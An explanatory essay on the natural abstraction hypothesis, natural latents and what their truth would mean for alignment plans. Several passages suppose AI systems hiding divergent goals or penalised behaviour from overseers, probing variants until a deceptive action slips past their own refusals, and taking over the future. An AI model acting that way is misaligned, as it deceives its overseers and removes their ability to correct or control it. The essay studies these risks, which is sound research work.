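# What proving or refuting the natural abstraction hypothesis would change for alignment plans

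## The hypothesis and why alignment plans depend on it

Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. People use concepts to express their intentions, as in "keep the patient healthy," "tell the user the truth," or "stop when an overseer tells you to." An AI system that learned from data also has concepts, in the sense of internal summaries that it formed while learning to predict and act, and that no engineer wrote down. If the system's concept of "healthy" differs from the doctor's, an instruction that uses the word can go wrong in ways the doctor never thinks to check.

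The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that such mismatches are the exception. In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what certain predictions need, as when a chip designer tracks voltages and ignores individual electrons. According to the hypothesis, good small summaries of the world exist, and many kinds of mind, including humans and AI systems, learn roughly the same ones. Most of the theory comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) lays out a programme for checking the idea.

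### A gas in a box

Wentworth's favourite example is a gas, such as the air in a sealed, insulated box. We can treat its molecules as tiny hard balls that bounce off each other and the walls without losing energy. A complete description would list every molecule's position and velocity. Suppose an observer has that list, with a very small error in each entry, and wants to predict what the gas will do next.

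The errors grow with every collision. If the observer has a molecule's direction wrong by a small angle Δθ, then after a flight of length L the molecule is LΔθ to the side of its predicted position. It therefore hits the next molecule at a slightly different point from the one forecast and rebounds in a direction that is wrong by roughly (L/d)Δθ, where d is the diameter of a molecule. Neighbouring molecules in air are about ten diameters apart, and a molecule usually travels further than that between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by at least ten, and twenty-five collisions multiply it by at least 10²⁵. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) estimates that a single molecule's trajectory loses its physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds, in which time a molecule moving at the typical speed of 500 metres per second travels five micrometres.

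Three quantities remain predictable because they stay constant: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, so an observer who starts with a small error in the total energy has the same small error an hour later. Once the other information about the gas's starting state is lost, the best available forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular speeds, worked out from those three numbers alone. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth concludes that the three numbers are the right summary for any mind, whether human, alien or superintelligent, because the gas itself determines which quantities stay predictable.

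A superintelligence would measure the gas more precisely, but this would barely extend its forecasts, because the error grows exponentially. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, instruments a million times more precise extend the forecast by only six collisions. Wentworth's *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* makes a related point with a toy calculation. If a function is chosen at random from all those with a million yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of its inputs still knows almost nothing about the output, with an advantage over a coin toss on the order of 2⁻⁵⁰ bits. Forecasting the gas's later state is much like predicting the output of such a function, except where the forecast concerns a conserved quantity.

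The example needs two qualifications. First, chaos does not, strictly, destroy information. A commenter on *A Primer on Chaos* points to Liouville's theorem, by which classical mechanics preserves all information, and suggests that chaos turns usable information into useless information. That wording is better, since what counts as useless depends on what an observer can measure and compute. Second, people disagree about how soon the gas as a whole becomes unpredictable. A 2024 forum question, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, concerns one mole of argon in a one-metre cube, with every atom's state known exactly except for an uncertainty of one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) in the position of one atom. The questioner thought that a perfect forecaster would do no better than 51% at predicting which half of the box will hold slightly more atoms twenty seconds later;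 another user expected more than 99.999% accuracy. Until the large-scale motions die down, then, a stronger mind may well track things about a gas that a weaker one cannot, and the two share a summary only for predictions far enough ahead.

A gas is also about the easiest case for the hypothesis, because physicists know exactly which of its quantities are conserved. Nobody has a similar list for a tree, let alone for an abstract concept like a promise.

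### What the hypothesis claims about minds

In 2021 Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts: the physical world allows small summaries, those summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of minds converge on them. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed his work in *Natural Abstractions*, partly in conversation with him, and divided the hypothesis more finely. They take the existence of good summaries as background and divide the rest into a claim about mathematics and a claim about minds, called universality, which has four parts.

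The first claim of the hypothesis is that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. Any mind is far smaller than the universe and has to discard nearly everything, and the idea is that minds discard mostly the same things. One mind may track a spinning gear's speed and another its temperature, but no mind tracks the thermal jiggling of one particular atom. Which minds the claim covers is unsettled. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include evolved brains and trained neural networks. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that his mathematics did not yet address the question.

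Under the hypothesis, the shared abstractions are also roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track a blend of the gear's speed and temperature, *a* times one plus *b* times the other, and varying *a* and *b* would give endless concepts that differ only slightly from each other. The claim is that minds don't use these blends. This matters when someone specifies a concept imprecisely. If concepts are discrete, a rough indication of "snow" still picks out snow, but if they vary continuously, it picks out something similar to snow, and the difference may not show until it matters.

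Wentworth's evidence for discreteness is how fast people learn words. A baby picks up "apple" from one or two examples, although by his estimate a learner that had to choose among all possible ways of sorting one-megabyte images would need something like two to the power of a million examples. Something must have narrowed the choice beforehand. This is a good argument that people share a short list of candidate concepts, but a weaker argument that an AI system has the same list, since babies and their parents have nearly the same brain. Chan and colleagues also mention a doubt about discreteness, Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many natural abstractions, all very similar, for the idea to be useful in alignment.

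The next claim is that general-purpose minds can learn each other's abstractions. Someone who grew up on the equator has no concept of snow but acquires one within minutes of seeing some. If this holds across kinds of mind, a future AI system might use concepts that people lack, but people could learn them. Chan and colleagues caution that a larger mind may track things in more detail than a human brain can hold, which could be the main obstacle for some plans.

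Finally, the minds the hypothesis covers include both humans and machine-learning models. Wentworth's early writing discussed this claim less than the others, but without it the others have no bearing on AI.

A separate, mathematical claim, which Chan and colleagues call the redundant information hypothesis, is that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry at once. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear turns, whereas the velocity of a single atom can be read only from that atom. Wentworth's natural latents are a later and more rigorous version of the same idea. Minds might converge on shared concepts even if redundancy is the wrong way to define them. They might also fail to converge in any useful way even if the mathematics is right, because a theorem about how much information two minds share doesn't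 determine how each of them encodes it. Chan and colleagues give the extreme case of a scrambling function that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. Its output holds all the information in the original but doesn't help anyone who wants to read it.

One problem with the definition is that it depends on which variables describe the system. Suppose two particles always sit on the same side of a line's midpoint. If we describe them by their two positions, each position carries information about the other. But if we use their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, the redundancy disappears, according to Chan and colleagues. Alignment plans rely mostly on universality, so a setback for the mathematics need not be a setback for them.

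### Sharing a concept and sharing a goal

The hypothesis is about the concepts an AI system uses, not its goals. Two chess players can both judge a position by material, open files and king safety, yet want opposite results. Likewise, if the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI system probably has a concept of honesty close to the human one, but that doesn't mean the system is honest.

Shared concepts can even help an AI system that works against its overseers. If training rewards some behaviour when nobody notices it and penalises it when somebody does, a system that understands what humans object to could learn to hide the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, an alignment plan can hope to find its target already represented inside the machine in recognisable form, but it still needs a way to make the machine aim at that target.

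### What would be lost

Wentworth gave the most direct account of the stakes in June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. The essay tries to explain why he is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. His diagnosis is that nearly all of the gap comes from one belief: Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. To show how much turns on this, Wentworth supposes that people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves and that human concepts cannot be translated faithfully into those systems' terms at all. On that supposition he strikes off the hopes of alignment research one after another:

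- Full value alignment goes, because the system has nothing that corresponds to human values.
- Instruction following goes, including the looser aim of getting the system to do what the user means, because the meanings of the words do not carry over.
- Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, goes as well, unless it happens to be so natural a concept that even a very alien mind has it.
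- A system that did want to keep humans around would be keeping "humans" in its own sense of the word, and might replace us with something cheaper that fits the sense equally well.
- Interpretability, the attempt to read a system's thoughts from its internal workings, yields at best loose correlations that break down in new situations.

He adds that such systems would know that their goals must eventually diverge from ours and would have reason to hide this. If the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts can be translated at reasonable length, and all of these options become available again.

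Wentworth himself calls the story oversimplified. In the bad case, he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long in the system's internal language, so instilling it would require extreme precision. The question then becomes how much error a plan can tolerate, rather than whether a concept translates, and plans may differ a good deal in this. A user who asks for a summary of a report can accept a slightly foreign notion of "summary", but a slightly foreign notion of human welfare is much harder to accept in a system that pursues it with superhuman competence. Wentworth gave the alien case itself a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

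Yudkowsky's reply weakens the argument in another way. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but he expected more divergence in concepts about actions, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". He thinks corrigibility and human values depend heavily on the thinker in this way. He also said that more of the disagreement was probably about whether machine-learning methods can robustly point a system in any intended direction, even when a short translation is available. Wentworth answered that his own hopes do not rest on aiming a system by such training either.

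The list contains two claims about each plan, that it fails without shared concepts and that shared concepts make it viable again. Each claim could be true of one plan and false of another, and the cases below test them separately.

### What could count as proof or refutation

No theorem covers the whole hypothesis, and none is likely to, since Wentworth regards it as mainly an empirical claim. He hoped for theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, but in 2023 Chan and colleagues found none for any form of universality, and no result on discreteness. The evidence from neural networks was mixed. Different image classifiers often learn similar features, but networks trained on a small algebra task learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same sequence of data. All of those networks were tiny compared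 with the systems of 2026. In his 2025 update, Wentworth still called the half of the problem that concerns minds wide open.

A single counterexample would not refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis allows some human concepts not to match natural boundaries. Proving it can therefore only mean showing that certain kinds of mind share certain kinds of concept to a stated accuracy, and refuting it means showing that they do not. Because each result covers only certain kinds of concept, a result about electrons may tell us very little about corrigibility.

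## Strong, weak and approximate versions, and how much error a plan can bear

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes in several strengths, and a plan that works under one of them can fail under a weaker one. From strongest to weakest, the claims are roughly these:

- (a) Human values are themselves a shared concept. A capable mind that learns about the world ends up with something close to the human idea of what is good, much as it ends up with the idea of temperature.
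- (b) Minds share the things that human values refer to. An AI system has concepts of people, pain and forests that match ours, but no ready-made concept of how we weigh them against each other.
- (c) The world offers a limited menu of concepts, and different minds may pick different items from it. An AI system might lack our concept of a promise but could learn it from a few examples.
- (d) Every human concept has a faithful translation into the system's internal terms, but the translation is very long.
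- (e) Human concepts have no faithful translation that would fit in the system at all.

These claims can hold for some concepts and fail for others. For example, an AI system could share our concept of a diamond but need a very long translation for our concept of dignity.

In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, the AI safety researcher known as davidad defends the strongest version. He argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. His opponent replies that no human or machine has found such an abstraction, that moral intuitions and moral systems both break down away from everyday experience, and that language models contradict themselves depending on the prompt. Davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to check, because he regained his confidence by talking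 to language models about the question and thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't capture the property. He also believes that most humans have not grasped the abstraction. If he is right about that, a system that had grasped it would aim at something other than what people now value, so his claim differs from (a) even if it is true.

Under (b), somebody still has to specify how the shared concepts combine into human values. This is harder than pointing at a finished concept, and how much harder depends on the length of the specification.

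### What a long translation costs

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth doesn't explain why a long translation should take such precision to instil, but a standard idealisation of learning gives a reason. Suppose the system writes each concept as a string of bits in its internal language, and no valid string is the beginning of another. Tossing coins produces a particular string of K bits with probability 2⁻ᴷ. A learner with a simplicity bias gives each concept that weight before it sees any data. A concept ten bits longer than a rival therefore starts about a thousand times less likely, and one a hundred bits longer about 10³⁰ times less likely.

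The five versions differ mainly in K. Under (a), picking the right concept out of a vocabulary of a million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Under (b), setting weights on a thousand shared concepts, each to one part in a thousand, takes about 10,000 bits, ignoring how values interact. A one-megabyte translation, a modest case of (d), takes eight million bits. These figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows how closely real neural networks follow the 2⁻ᴷ rule, and no general method exists for computing the length of the shortest description.

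Training has to make up for the low starting weight. Suppose people train the system with yes-or-no labels, such as "this patient is healthy," and never make a mistake. Let P be the probability that the learner assigned to the whole set of labels before seeing them. By Bayes' rule, the intended concept ends up with weight 2⁻ᴷ/P, so it outweighs all its rivals combined only once P is below 2 × 2⁻ᴷ. A label halves P if the learner gave it a probability of one half, and leaves P unchanged if the learner gave it a probability of one. If every label had probability one half, the 20-bit concept would need about 20 labels and the megabyte translation about eight million.

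A large company could probably pay for eight million labels, but the labels also have to come from cases where the intended concept and its shorter alternatives disagree, and that condition is harder to meet. Suppose a shorter concept agrees with "healthy" on every patient whom doctors can assess, and differs only for patients kept alive by a treatment that nobody has invented yet. No number of labels from today's hospitals will then count against the shorter concept, so it keeps the full advantage of being shorter.

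Much of K may also be a dictionary between human terms and the system's terms, which the learner would need to learn only once. If the dictionary makes up most of K, each further concept would add little length. One commenter on Wentworth's post expects language models to have built such a translation layer already, because they train on so much English.

Wentworth's toy example is an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its model includes every particle in every human, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a human, so an instruction would need a full quantum-level specification. A sceptic in the thread suggested avoiding this by having the system simulate a wise philosopher and read off his opinions. Another commenter answered that this works only while training can check the system against the real philosopher. The system might instead have learned to predict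 the sound waves in one region of the philosopher's room, or the contents of the computer memory that held his books. These match his opinions during training, but they stop matching once he leaves the room or somebody reuses the memory, and by then there are no labels to show which of them people meant.

The sceptic found this far-fetched, since a system that failed in this way would visibly do worse on new data and its developer would have strong reason to fix it. Wentworth also said he was playing devil's advocate. I think the quantum example is most useful for showing how a translation can be short and correct on every case anyone checks, yet still refer to the wrong thing.

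Version (e) is hard to believe as a claim about all human concepts. As another commenter points out, a system with no route into human concepts could not read our physics textbooks and would have to redo our experiments. It would learn slowly at first, unlike a language model trained on human writing. This argument leaves open whether particular concepts fail to translate.

### Which concepts are likely to match

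Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's post in effect predicts where concepts will fall on the list: those about nature will match best, those about actions less well, and reflective ones, whose boundaries depend on the thinker, worst. He suggests that an AI system may have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a feature of the environment and the system may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different kinds of method. He adds that the concept may be general enough for the AI to have a matching one anyway.

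When someone asked for examples, the reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Marriage is not reflective, even though it wouldn't exist without human minds, because we can find out whether two people are married from law, custom and what the couple do, without consulting our own reactions. Much of what people value is reflective. Happiness, pain and having some control over one's own future are all states of the person who cares about them. A contrasting example from the thread is a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe, whose goal concerns the robot only to the extent that the robot is blue.

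One commenter objected that this argument proves too much, since humans also differ from each other internally. By the same reasoning, anyone who asks another person to "be helpful" and gives them enough power should expect a disaster. Another commenter replied that human brains share an architecture, which keeps the differences small. The objector agreed that this is a matter of degree and asked how much difference is too much.

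A more substantial reply is that human behaviour depends on human internals just as human values do, so an AI system that predicts people has to model those internals. People act enough like goal-seekers that an efficient model would probably have an explicit variable for their goals. With less confidence, the same commenter expects the model to include what a person would come to value after growing up and thinking more, since this idea is already useful to anyone watching a young cousin grow up. Somebody objected that people's professed values differ from what they actually pursue. The answer was that a good predictor needs both, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in forecasting students' mistakes.

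Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI system won't use "easy to understand" internally the way a human does, and seemed surprised that anyone would expect it to. But he thought, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans.

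That narrows Yudkowsky's point but doesn't refute it, because a system can model a concept without using it in its own reasoning. One commenter who rejects the hypothesis compares this to an adult listening to a four-year-old explain politics in terms of Good people and Evil people. The adult understands perfectly but would never plan anything in those terms. This would defeat a plan that relies on the system reasoning in human concepts, but a plan that only has to locate a human concept inside the system and attach a goal to it could still work. People also dispute whether corrigibility is one of the reflective concepts.

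### Approximation is safe if it holds everywhere

How much difference is too much depends on where the difference lies. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy for what someone wants stops tracking it once somebody optimises the proxy. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth illustrates this with the story of a Soviet nail factory, which makes huge numbers of thumbtacks when planners count nails and big useless chunks of metal when they weigh nails. He argues that such proxies fail because they don't generalise, and that approximation has little to do with it. The count and the weight were reasonable measures of ordinary production, but they were not even roughly right for the kinds of output the factory moved to.

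A proxy that is roughly right for every available plan is safe to optimise, and Wentworth gives the size of the loss without a proof. The proof is short. Let V(x) be the true value of plan x and P(x) its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let x be the plan with the highest true value and y the plan with the highest proxy score. Then

V(y) ≥ P(y) − e ≥ P(x) − e ≥ V(x) − 2e.

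The first step holds because the proxy overrates y by at most e, the second because y has the highest proxy score, and the third because the proxy underrates x by at most e. So if we score plans out of 100 and the proxy is never off by more than one point, the plan it ranks highest is at most two points worse than the best plan. The loss can be exactly two points if the proxy underrates the best plan by one point and overrates a plan two points worse by one point, because the two plans then tie. The 2e limit doesn't depend on the number of plans, so it is the same for a system that compares ten trillion plans as for one that compares ten.

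The assumption is demanding, though, because e has to bound the error in value for every plan, including plans nobody has thought of. A concept can be right in nearly every case and still fail this test. If a system's concept of "human" also covers the cheaper replacements that Wentworth worries about, the error for a plan that replaces humans with them is the whole value of humanity. One commenter on Wentworth's post wondered whether such successors might still be human in the ways that matter, as an uploaded mind might be, and the size of e depends on the answer. The natural latents theorem also has error terms, but they are averages over a probability distribution, so they don't bound the error for each plan.

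Some proxies do hold up under pressure. Wentworth's example is a piece of secure electronics that leaks a radio signal. Ensuring that the leak has zero correlation with the internal signals doesn't make the device secure, because correlation only detects straight-line relationships. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is exactly zero, yet a listener can tell whenever the signal is 0, which reveals about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the engineer instead ensures zero mutual information, which measures statistical dependence of any kind, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak. Information theorists found the right definition for this problem, but nobody has yet found one for "healthy" or "honest".

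### When the proxy fails for one plan in a million

Suppose a proxy is exactly right except for one plan in a million, which it overrates enough to rank above every sound plan. An AI system draws n plans at random, scores them with the proxy and carries out the highest-scoring one. It carries out a flawed plan whenever the draw contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

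| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is a flawed plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 |

Every row of the table uses the same proxy. It is about as good as the truth for a system that compares ten plans, and nearly certain to fail for one that compares ten million. How useful a weak version of the hypothesis is therefore depends on how hard the AI system optimises. If human and AI concepts match in all but a few strange situations, that may be plenty for an assistant that picks the best of a handful of drafts, but useless for a system that searches widely for the best way to run an economy.

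Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem. If one plan in a million is flawed, a developer who checks a thousand random plans has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flawed one, and would need to check about three million for a 95% chance. Optimising the proxy and inspecting the plans that score highest on it is more efficient, but it only works if people can recognise a flawed plan.

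The size of the overrating also matters, because the dangerous errors are those that make a flawed plan score higher than the best sound plans. If one sound plan in a thousand scores higher than the flawed plan, more search soon finds one that scores higher. The chance of choosing the flawed plan then peaks at about 0.0004, when the system compares around a thousand plans, and falls as it compares more.

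The table is too optimistic for two reasons. First, real systems don't draw plans at random, and a planner that repeatedly adjusts a plan to raise its score can reach extreme scores after far fewer evaluations. Second, the risk from weak searches accumulates. A system that chooses among ten plans a hundred thousand times has compared a million in all, so it has a 63% chance of carrying out a flawed plan at least once. People can tolerate that if each mistake is small and correctable, but not if one mistake is enough to end the process.

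### Alien motives without disaster

The argument for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concerns the bottom row of the table. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs it in four steps. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world such a system most wants is nearly worthless by human standards. A superintelligent system could take over and get what it most wants. So if people build superintelligence with current methods, they end up with a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith wrote his reply shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, and notes that he speaks only for himself.

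He doubts the first step. Developers first train current systems on vast amounts of human writing, so the systems have concepts like "honesty" and "helpfulness" before later training shapes their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim early humans at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. He also complains that pessimists count episodes of bizarre AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many uneventful cases as evidence that it is easier. Still, he finds it plausible that a full understanding of today's systems would show that their motives are quite alien, and he asks what follows if so.

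He accepts the pessimists' claim that if a system has even slightly wrong long-term goals and optimises the future for them extremely hard, the result is roughly worthless. But he rejects the assumption that safety requires a system we would trust to optimise the future that hard. He would rather aim for systems that follow instructions safely. For this, the most important motives are those that lead a system to refuse rogue options, such as deceiving its overseers. These motives apply to actions as they come up, and they need not be human-like as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the system actually meets. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data.

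The table's arithmetic also applies to refusals. Suppose a system refuses every action it recognises as deceptive, but its alien concept of deception misses one deceptive action in a million. If deception wouldn't serve any of the system's aims, it will take a missed action only by accident. If deception would serve one, the system has a reason to try variants until one passes, and after ten million random variants the chance that at least one passes is 0.99995. Doctored images fool classifiers in the same way, because someone searched for changes that would cause an error.

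So an alien concept of deception does not lead to disaster by itself, but it does when combined with a goal that makes the gaps worth finding and enough search to find them. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy", and adds that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that alien drives could hold up well enough, especially in systems of intermediate ability. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than humans, and if people have to do so with early generations, he wants them to move to something better quickly.

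## Translation with a guarantee: the natural latents theorem

A person who wants the old oak in her garden to survive cares about the tree, not about quantum fields, and people valued trees long before anyone knew that trees consist of them. The inputs to her values are latent variables, meaning quantities in her model of the world that she cannot observe directly but uses to explain what she sees. For example, she infers that the oak is alive from its leaves, its buds and the green under its bark. An AI system that looks after the oak for her has to find the matching variable in its own model, which may have a very different structure.

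Wentworth named this the pointers problem in 2020. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* restates it and adds that tracking the human concept is not enough. A system could have an accurate idea of "what she calls an oak" and use it only to predict what she will say. To serve her, it has to connect its goals to the variable that the phrase refers to.

A goal can be connected to the matching variable only if that variable exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when it must exist.

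### Same predictions, different insides

The theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These might be an oak's leaves this summer and next summer, or two halves of a long series of die rolls. Alice and Bob agree on every prediction about X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may have nothing in common. Alice might explain the rolls by a single biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network.

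Models that agree on predictions need not agree on latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point that two theories can make all the same testable predictions and still differ completely in their internal structure. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, studies the problem in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores with a few hidden traits. Even if a researcher knows the number of traits and has resolved the other standard ambiguities, the traits themselves are still not fully determined.

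Alice therefore wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's latents, Λ_B, whatever those are. Wentworth and Lorell require only that Bob's latents explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

### Two conditions and a short proof

The conditions use two measures from information theory. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains on average after someone has seen X₁. The conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the dependence that remains between X₁ and X₂ once someone knows Λ. A latent Λ satisfies

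- mediation, if I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med, so that Λ accounts for nearly all the dependence between the two parts;
- redundancy, if H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red, so that either part alone nearly determines Λ.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of the gas, because each chunk gives almost the same temperature reading and the chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

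The theorem is that if Λ_A satisfies redundancy and Λ_B satisfies mediation, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

With zero errors, Bob's latents determine Alice's exactly. The intuition is that all the information the two parts share has to pass through Λ_B. Both parts carry the value of Λ_A, so it must have passed through too. The algebra takes two steps. First, split the uncertainty about Λ_A according to whether X₁ would resolve it:

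H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = H(Λ_A | Λ_B, X₁) + I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B).

The first term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ_A and extra knowledge never increases entropy. For the second term, adding X₂ to one side can only increase the information, so

I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

The last step works because X₂ also nearly determines Λ_A, so X₁ adds little. The two latents come from different models, but the argument holds for any joint distribution consistent with both.

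If Λ_A satisfies both conditions, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest one. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that the conditions are necessary. X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so X₁ counts as a mediator and Bob may use it as his latent. Alice's guarantee covers that case only if X₁ determines Λ_A. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine Λ_A, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition. But a Bob who memorises half the data would be unusual. If a concept fails the conditions, Alice loses a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, though the minds she actually meets may still share the concept, for instance because they learned it from human writing.

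### Two hundred rolls of a die

Suppose a die is weighted, and Alice considers every frequency of sixes from 0 to 1 equally likely. She sees 200 rolls, where X₁ is the first hundred and X₂ is the second. If sixes come up about a sixth of the time, she can estimate their frequency from either half with a standard error of √(1/6 × 5/6 ÷ 100), or about 0.04.

The exact frequency is a perfect mediator, since the rolls are independent once Alice knows it. But it fails the redundancy condition badly, because 100 rolls cannot settle a number with infinitely many digits. Alice can round the frequency, but then some dependence between the halves goes unexplained. Looking only at sixes, the errors are roughly these:

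| What Alice's latent records | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 0 |
| Whether sixes make up more than half the rolls | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Which fifth of the range from 0 to 1 the frequency is in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The exact frequency | 0 | no limit |

Bob has a neural network that makes the same predictions as Alice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses a similar case to derive three conclusions about the network's internals.

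If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the halves, those activations must encode Alice's rounded frequency. Here a coarse latent gives a stronger guarantee. For "more than half", the redundancy errors add up to about 0.26 bits. The best guess of a variable has an error probability of at most half the variable's conditional entropy in bits, so anyone who could decode the activations would guess wrong at most 13% of the time. For the fifths, the limit is 46%, but it drops below 5% with 10,000 rolls in each half.

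If the researcher instead finds activations whose values can be determined from either half of the data alone, Alice's latent must determine those activations. For this guarantee, she should use the exact frequencies as her latent, because they mediate perfectly between the halves. The activations may contain less information than her latent, such as only the combined rate of ones and twos.

Activations that do both carry the same information as Alice's bias, up to the errors.

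Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with a coin. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 bits if we count the two redundancy errors separately.

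### A proof that failed, and a replacement

The exact frequency is a sensible concept that fails the redundancy condition only because it has too many digits. An earlier, looser version of the condition requires only that I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) be small, meaning that someone who has seen one half learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The exact frequency meets this version with an error of about half a bit, since going from 100 rolls to 200 narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. Latents that meet the looser condition are called stochastic natural latents, and those that meet the stricter one are called deterministic.

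The looser condition weakens the guarantee, though. If Alice adds the result of a private coin toss to her latent, the latent still meets the condition, because the rolls contain no information about the coin. But Bob's latents cannot determine the result of her toss. Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 version used stochastic latents, and in their forum post for *Natural Latents* they describe an "ugly and confusing caveat" running through that version. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors, and in April 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof.

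They announced a proof themselves on 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof first replaces the latent with a random draw from the latent's distribution given one of the two parts. The new latent then meets one of the conditions exactly, and the other errors were supposed to grow by at most a fixed factor. The rest of the proof improves the new latent as far as possible and merges its overlapping values until the result is deterministic.

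Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof to learn the technique. After about twenty hours they found a flaw in the replacement step, and with Lorell's help they showed that the errors can grow without limit. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes their search. The theorem in *Natural Latents* did not depend on the broken step, because it concerns deterministic latents from the start. But the flaw removed the assurance that considering only deterministic latents loses no generality.

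Two partial results followed within months. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved the replacement step with error measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit. The original measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can grow without limit when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the other. Harwood and Gillen looked for counterexamples numerically. With two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and searches with three-valued variables found no larger ratio. For the die, the ratio is about 1.5, since the fifths have a total error of about 1.5 bits and the exact frequency about 1.0 under the looser condition.

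The August 2025 post now links to a new proof, dated 11 August 2026. The new proof has been public for about eight weeks, about as long as the first had been when Harwood and Gillen reported its flaw. If the new proof holds up, a researcher who finds a stochastic latent will know that a deterministic latent also exists, with the full translation guarantee. This would be useful in practice because Wentworth and Lorell consider stochastic latents relatively easy to find in data.

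### Information without a readable form

Entropy measures what someone could work out with unlimited computation, so the theorem's conclusion can hold perfectly even if Bob's network stores Alice's concept only in scrambled form, like the output of the practically irreversible function in the first section. The theorem also sets no limit on the length of the translation, which could be a lookup table larger than the network. So the theorem is compatible with every version of the hypothesis in the previous section, including the one in which no faithful translation would fit in the system.

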